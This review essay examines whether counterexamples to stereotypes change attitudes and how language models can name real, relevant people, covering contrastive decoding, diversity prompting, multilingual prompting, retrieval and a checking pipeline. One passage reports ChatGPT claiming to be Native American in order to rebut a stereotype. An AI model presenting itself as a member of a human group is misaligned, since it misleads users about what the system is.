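*(When) Do Counterattitudinal Exemplars Shift Implicit Racial Evaluations?* (Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test. The team, which included Dasgupta, ran seven preregistered experiments with 6,953 volunteers. Two close replications of the original experiment found no shift in automatic attitudes. Two more experiments ruled out the explanations that people had subtyped the examples or that the examples weren't admirable or hateful enough.

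The effect returned when the researchers drew attention to the pattern that the Black people were admirable and the white people were not. Across all seven experiments, participants who remembered this pattern better also shifted more. Seeing admired people in passing may therefore have little effect unless the viewer notices what they have in common. A reply to a stereotype has an advantage because it states the group and the trait outright.

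However, these experiments did not really test counterexamples. Kurdi and colleagues note that most of the admired Black people were famous for entertainment, sport or spiritual leadership, fields in which Americans already associate Black people with success. Such people challenge a negative attitude but not a particular stereotype. Michael Jordan, one of the examples in 2001, fits the stereotype that Black people are athletic. The experimenters also measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether any change lasted.

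Research on children gives some support to naming individuals. A common response to "Boys are good at math" is that girls can be good at math too, which still treats gender as the relevant category. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which four-year-olds held less rigid beliefs about gender after hearing a statement about one child ("Well, John is good at math") or about children in general. The statement about John helps by making the claim about a person instead of a group, not by giving a counterexample, since John is a boy who is good at math.

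Counterexamples can also discourage the people they are meant to encourage, and their effects can vary between readers who all accept that they are true. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which women read biographies of people in atypical roles, such as a female surgeon and a male nurse. Afterwards, the women saw themselves less as leaders and were less interested in traditionally male jobs. In another study they cite, role models led more young women to apply for technical jobs but did not lead more young men to apply for jobs in health care.

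### The harm a wrong name can do

The most obvious harm is misinformation. Mun and colleagues warn that automatic replies can spread falsehoods about social groups. Readers who dislike prejudice may be the least likely to question them. An invented Ethiopian scientist could end up in a school presentation or on a web page, where a later language model might learn the name as fact. Fraser and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to use inaccurate replies even if they changed people's minds, and advise against using ChatGPT to write counterexamples or statistical replies.

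A second harm falls on the person named. Calling Ryan Reynolds Ethiopian is absurd and probably harmless, but a false claim about someone's religion or sexuality can be serious. OLMo-7B, for example, listed Barack and Michelle Obama as a homosexual marriage. Famous people can at least correct such claims publicly, but a private person may never find out, and in some countries the claim could put them in danger. A true statement about someone's sexuality can also do harm if it reveals what they had chosen to keep private.

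The reply also connects the person with the insult. Someone listed as an Ethiopian who is not dirty becomes part of an argument about whether Ethiopians are dirty, probably without having agreed to it. Replies that describe what a person does, such as designing bridges, avoid some of this because they don't repeat the accusation.

ChatGPT sometimes countered a stereotype by speaking as a member of the group. In response to the stereotype that Native Americans are alcoholics, it joked that being Native American didn't mean it had a drinking problem. It used itself as the counterexample, although it has no ethnicity and can't drink. Fraser and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT should not claim to belong to any human social group.

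Finally, a wrong name can strengthen the stereotype. Someone who believes that Ethiopians are dirty and is given Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds as counterexamples could take the mistake as a sign that there are no real counterexamples. Prejudiced readers also have the strongest motive to check a reply that contradicts them. The people the reply was supposed to persuade are therefore the most likely to find its errors, while readers who already agree with it pass the errors on.

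## Ways to get correct counterexamples

A model can name the wrong person because it gives too little weight to part of the request, because it recalls too few suitable people, or because it guesses instead of stopping. A remedy for one cause may not help with the others. For instance, giving the word "female" more weight won't help a model that has learned about hardly any women in the field.

### Giving a neglected condition more weight

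Zhang and colleagues designed a remedy for overshadowing that works while the model generates text and needs no extra training. It compares the model's probabilities for the full request with those for the same request with one word removed.

Let x be a request for female AI scientists, and let x′ be the same request without "female". For each plausible next token y, the software calculates

r(y) = log( p(y | x) / p(y | x′) )

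This is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how strongly two things are connected. If r is close to zero for every token, removing "female" makes almost no difference, so the model is probably neglecting it. The software can't predict which word the model will neglect, so it removes each word in turn.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) add up the negative values of r, which belong to tokens that the word makes less likely, and add a bonus for tokens that are plausible only when the word is present. By these formulas, a total well above zero means the word has brought in new candidates, though the paper's text describes the sign the other way round.

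Once the software has found a neglected word, it uses contrastive decoding. It first discards any token with less than 1% of the probability of the most likely one, then ranks most of the remaining tokens by r instead of p(y | x). Tokens that are plausible only when the word is present get a similar adjustment. An invented example that treats each name as a single token shows the effect.

| Candidate | Probability with "female" | Probability without "female" | r |
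|---|---|---|---|
| Famous man | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.29 |
| Real woman in the field | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Woman who doesn't exist | 0.04 | 0.005 | 2.08 |

Ordinary decoding would most often pick the famous man. Contrastive decoding ranks the real woman above him, but it ranks the invented woman first because "female" raises the probability of any woman's name. A stricter cut-off would remove the invented woman, but it would also remove real women whose names the model gives a low probability. The method therefore helps the model meet the condition in the request, but it doesn't help ensure that the person exists.

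### How well contrastive decoding worked

The 2024 paper reports that the method detected neglected conditions with an F1 score of up to 82%. F1 combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The scores were lower on the gender questions (43% to 68%) and on a set called Celebrity (64% to 74%), which the paper doesn't describe. The models made errors on more than 80% of the Celebrity questions, so a detector that always predicted an error would have scored 89% to 93% on that set, if the researchers calculated F1 in the usual way.

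The same paper reports that contrastive decoding reduced errors by 11.2% to 39.4%. These are relative reductions, so many errors remained.

| Model, Celebrity questions | Errors before | Errors after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 65.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.1% | 76.4% | 11.2% |

Repeating the neglected condition in the prompt did worse. On the Celebrity questions, it raised the error rate slightly for two models and lowered it by about five points for the third.

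On synthetic data, contrastive decoding cut Llama-2-7B's errors by 31.6% when common facts outnumbered rare ones by 10 to 1, but by only 14.0% at 100 to 1. It may therefore help least with the people who are hardest to name.

The 2025 version, called CoDA, raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on questions about the dates of made-up events from 41.4% to 65.0%. It also helped when a prompt asked for a proverb with an unusual last word, such as "thoughts" after "Actions speak louder than". Scores on five general tests changed by less than three points. The 2025 tests used only models with up to 13 billion parameters, and none asked for a list of real people. CoDA also needs the model's token probabilities, so people can't use it in an ordinary chat window.

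### Getting past the most famous names

Some methods try to widen the range of people that a model names. *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models* (Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, tested on Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The prompts covered 105 professions and included "Name some CEOs that inspire you." The model first answers, then writes several critiques of how its answer lacks diversity. It uses all the critiques to write several new drafts and votes for the best one.

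They measured the variety of each answer by its entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of people in each category. An answer that names only men has a gender entropy of 0, and one with equal numbers of men and women has an entropy of 1. In one example, the model first named Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Its final list of ten people, which included Mary Barra and Ginni Rometty, had an entropy of 0.72.

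Average gender entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and to 0.49 when the prompt also included worked examples. Instructing the model to be diverse raised it only to 0.03. Part of the gain came from the model naming people more often. Flan-PaLM originally named people in only 26% of its answers, and answers without names counted as 0 entropy. Among answers with names, the average still rose from about 0.08 to 0.35 without worked examples, so most of the gain did not come from naming people more often.

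When a prompt asked for a specific group, such as female musicians, the method also increased ethnic variety, and almost all the people named were still women. This is an easy case, though, because many female musicians are famous.

Lahoti and colleagues don't report checking whether the people existed or worked in the requested profession. They took gender and ethnicity from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people and things, so an invented person missing from it might not have affected the score. Human raters compared the answers for diversity and helpfulness but not for accuracy. The voting step also leaves out accuracy, because the model votes on which draft is most diverse and which best answers the question. The final list of CEOs included Gates, Rometty and Jeff Bezos, none of whom was still a CEO in 2023.

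### Asking in more than one language

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, prompted a model in English, Chinese and Japanese, requesting ten names each time, and combined the answers into a list of up to 30. Each prompt also described the model as a speaker of that language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variety of GPT-4o's answers by nationality, ethnicity and region was 0.315 with ordinary English prompts, 0.370 with English prompts that requested a diverse list, and 0.415 with the combined languages.

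Unlike Lahoti and colleagues, this team checked some of the names. They sampled 420 names that a model had labelled as Chinese and had three people search Google and Wikipedia for each one to see whether someone with that name worked in the stated profession.

| Prompt | Valid names, asked in Chinese | Valid names, asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the model as a Chinese speaker | 92 of 105 | 77 of 105 |
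| Also gives it a name, birthplace and favourite food | 97 of 105 | 85 of 105 |

Asking in Chinese reduced the share of invalid names from 27% to 12% with the simpler prompt, and from 19% to 8% with the more detailed one. This suggests that a model can recall some people more easily in the language used to write about them. The checkers lived in the United States and weren't required to read Chinese, so they may have rejected some real people who appear only on Chinese pages. A search for a common name can also turn up a different person in the same job.

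Asking in Amharic as well as English might therefore help someone find Ethiopian scientists, but Wang and colleagues checked only Chinese names. Weaker models may struggle with less widely used languages. The two Llama models in the study failed preliminary tests in Nepali, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian, so the team left both models out of that part of the study.

A varied list can still lack the people a user wants. *Proportionate Diversification of Top-k LLM Results using Database Queries* (2023) proposes taking the real proportions of groups from a database and asking the model to match them. For a profession in which 5% of workers are men, a list of 20 people would include one man. This suits a request for typical workers but not for counterexamples.

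### Looking people up in a database

Retrieval, which means fetching information from an outside source, addresses weak recall directly. It also avoids the reversal curse, since models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt. In a structured source such as Wikidata, each entry records facts like occupation and gender separately. A program can take the set of nurses and the set of men and return everyone who is in both:

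answers = nurses ∩ men

The program applies both conditions exactly, so a common association can't override either one. The result also doesn't depend on how often people have written about each nurse, as long as the nurse has an entry.

Many people have no Wikipedia biography, including more than nine in ten of the American biology professors in the 2024 census, and most nurses are much less prominent than professors. Searching the open web reaches more people but tends to favour those who are easy to find. In the physics audit, it did little to improve the accuracy of names.

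Entries can also be incomplete. Lahoti and colleagues warn that knowledge graphs cover some demographic groups poorly and may contain wrong or outdated information about them. Each condition added to a search makes it more likely that a needed fact is missing. If a database records each of three facts independently for 80% of people, it records all three for only about 51%.

Exclusion causes a more serious problem. A program could answer a request for sober Scots by taking everyone listed as Scottish and removing everyone listed as a heavy drinker:

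answers = Scots − heavy drinkers

Searching a database for Scots with no record of drinking would return almost every Scot in it, because entries rarely mention drinking habits. A missing record doesn't show that someone is sober. For traits like this, a program needs direct evidence of the absence, such as an interview in which the person mentions not drinking.

### Searches that combine or exclude conditions

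Many search systems handle "and" and "not" badly. A dense retriever represents the query and each document as a list of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are most similar to the query's. *LogiCoL* (2025) found that retrievers trained in the usual way could not tell a query for films set in Libya and Tunisia from one for films set in Libya but not in Tunisia. A search for nurses who are not women could therefore return mostly the same pages as a search for nurses who are women.

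*Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (Degenhart, Timman and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on such queries. One of its tests, QUEST, has 1,727 queries over about 325,000 Wikipedia pages. The best methods found only 42% of the correct answers in their first 100 results, and keyword search found 20%. Queries with "and" or "not" were harder than queries that used "or" or had just one condition.

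The same study also included a test with 50,000 invented people, each with a list of likes. A typical query was "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" The ranking from QUEST reversed on this test. Keyword search found 84% of the correct people on queries that combined conditions, while the retriever from *LogiCoL*, which had tied for first on QUEST, found under 2%. Its success on QUEST may therefore have come from recognising related topics rather than applying the conditions. However, the test favours keyword search because the lists of likes use exactly the same words as the queries, whereas real pages about male nurses may never contain the phrase "male nurse".

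The methods were much better at judging pages than at finding them. In another experiment, Degenhart and colleagues gave language models every correct page for each query, along with ten wrong ones, and had them rate each page. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters reached 0.89 on QUEST and 0.97 on the invented people. With so few wrong pages, the task was easier than sorting real search results, but it wasn't trivial, since an older ranking model scored only 0.16 and 0.03 on the same pages.

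Splitting the request into separate conditions also helped. A model with seven billion parameters scored 0.75 on QUEST when it judged the whole request at once. It scored 0.87 when a larger model first split the request, the smaller model judged each condition, and a program combined the results.

Other recent work focuses on queries that exclude something. *Logical Consistency is Vital* (2025) introduces a test with 366 queries, such as one for Allen Ginsberg's works other than "Howl". *E-SENS* (2026) describes a method that scores documents against the excluded part of the query and lowers the rank of those that match it. *E-SENS* notes that the method can't distinguish a valid answer that mentions the excluded thing in passing from a document mainly about it. This matters for counterexamples, since the best evidence that a Scot is sober may be an article about why she gave up alcohol.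 The method could rank that article lower because it mentions drinking so often.

### One request from start to finish

These results support collecting more names than the user needs and then checking each one. Suppose a user wants the names of ten male midwives to counter the claim that only women do the job. The numbers below are invented.

The system first splits the request into the four tests for a counterexample. The person must exist, be a midwife, not be a woman and be relevant. Relevance is easy to overlook here. Eighteenth-century doctors such as William Smellie, who practised as "man-midwives", pass the first three tests but reveal little about who becomes a midwife today.

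Next, the system collects candidates by prompting the model in several languages, querying a database and searching professional journals. This gives 60 different names. Suppose published sources document 40 suitable men, 16 of whom are among the 60.

It then checks each name against pages about that person, asking a separate question for each test. This helps because a model may list someone wrongly but answer correctly when asked directly, as ChatGPT did about Hillary Clinton's birthplace. Details such as a workplace help confirm that two pages describe the same person rather than two people who share a name. If no source settles a question, the name doesn't pass.

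In the table, precision is the share of remaining names that are correct, and coverage is the share of the 40 suitable men still on the list.

| Stage | Names left | Correct names | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates collected | 60 | 16 | 27% | 40% |
| The person exists | 48 | 16 | 33% | 40% |
| The person is a midwife | 28 | 14 | 50% | 35% |
| The person is a man | 16 | 10 | 63% | 25% |
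| The example is relevant | 9 | 8 | 89% | 20% |

Checking raises precision from 27% to 89% but halves coverage. It removes eight suitable men because the sources about them are unclear or lack the needed information. Another 24 never appeared among the candidates, so checking cannot recover them, and finding more names requires searching more sources. One wrong name also passes the check, perhaps because a source is mistaken.

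The user asked for ten names, but only nine passed. The system should return the nine with their sources and state that it couldn't confirm a tenth. Eight of the 51 rejected names were correct, so picking one of them at random as the tenth would have a 16% chance of being right.

No study has tested this whole procedure on counterexamples. Degenhart and colleagues provide good evidence for separating the search from the judging, but the relevant facts were clearer in the pages they used than they would be in most pages about midwives. The procedure also takes more work than giving a single answer. For a famous person, checking one reliable page may be enough.

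### Evidence about a person's identity

In many studies, researchers guess people's nationality or ethnicity from their names. Wang and colleagues had a model guess both this way, and about 90% of its guesses looked right when they checked a small sample.

A program that guesses demographics from names may be accurate enough to estimate how varied a large set of names is, but not to describe individuals. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a list of ten people will be entirely correct about 35% of the time. Errors may also be more common for the people a user is looking for, such as a Black physicist whose name the program associates with white people.

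A better source is what people have said publicly about themselves, for example in an interview or on their own website. A system that relies on such statements will miss many suitable people, since most never publish one. This is acceptable because guesses about religion or sexuality can do harm. A statement made in a small private group shouldn't count as public just because a search engine can find it.

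Gender usually needs less caution, since biographies and staff pages often use pronouns that the person has chosen or approved. But databases can record it crudely. Lahoti and colleagues had only the labels "male", "female" and "other", and they acknowledge that "other" poorly represents the genders it covers.

### When a statistic answers better than a name

Some users ask for a name when they want to know how common something is, which even 20 correct names couldn't show. A user who asks for a woman biology professor to show that such people aren't rare would learn more from the 2024 census, in which 36% of the professors were women.

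Statistics need checking as carefully as names do. A usable figure comes with the population, place and date it covers, and a source the reader can find. It should also measure the trait in question. For instance, the share of Scots who drank alcohol last week doesn't show how many are drunkards.

For insults such as "Ethiopian people are dirty", there may be no suitable statistic and no fair way to choose a name. A general statement that cleanliness varies from person to person in every country is more accurate than a list of supposedly clean Ethiopians, and it doesn't link anyone's name to the insult.

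Names are still the better answer when the user needs a particular person, such as a speaker for a school careers day or a scientist to write about. They can also disprove a claim that allows no exceptions, such as the claim that men can't be midwives.
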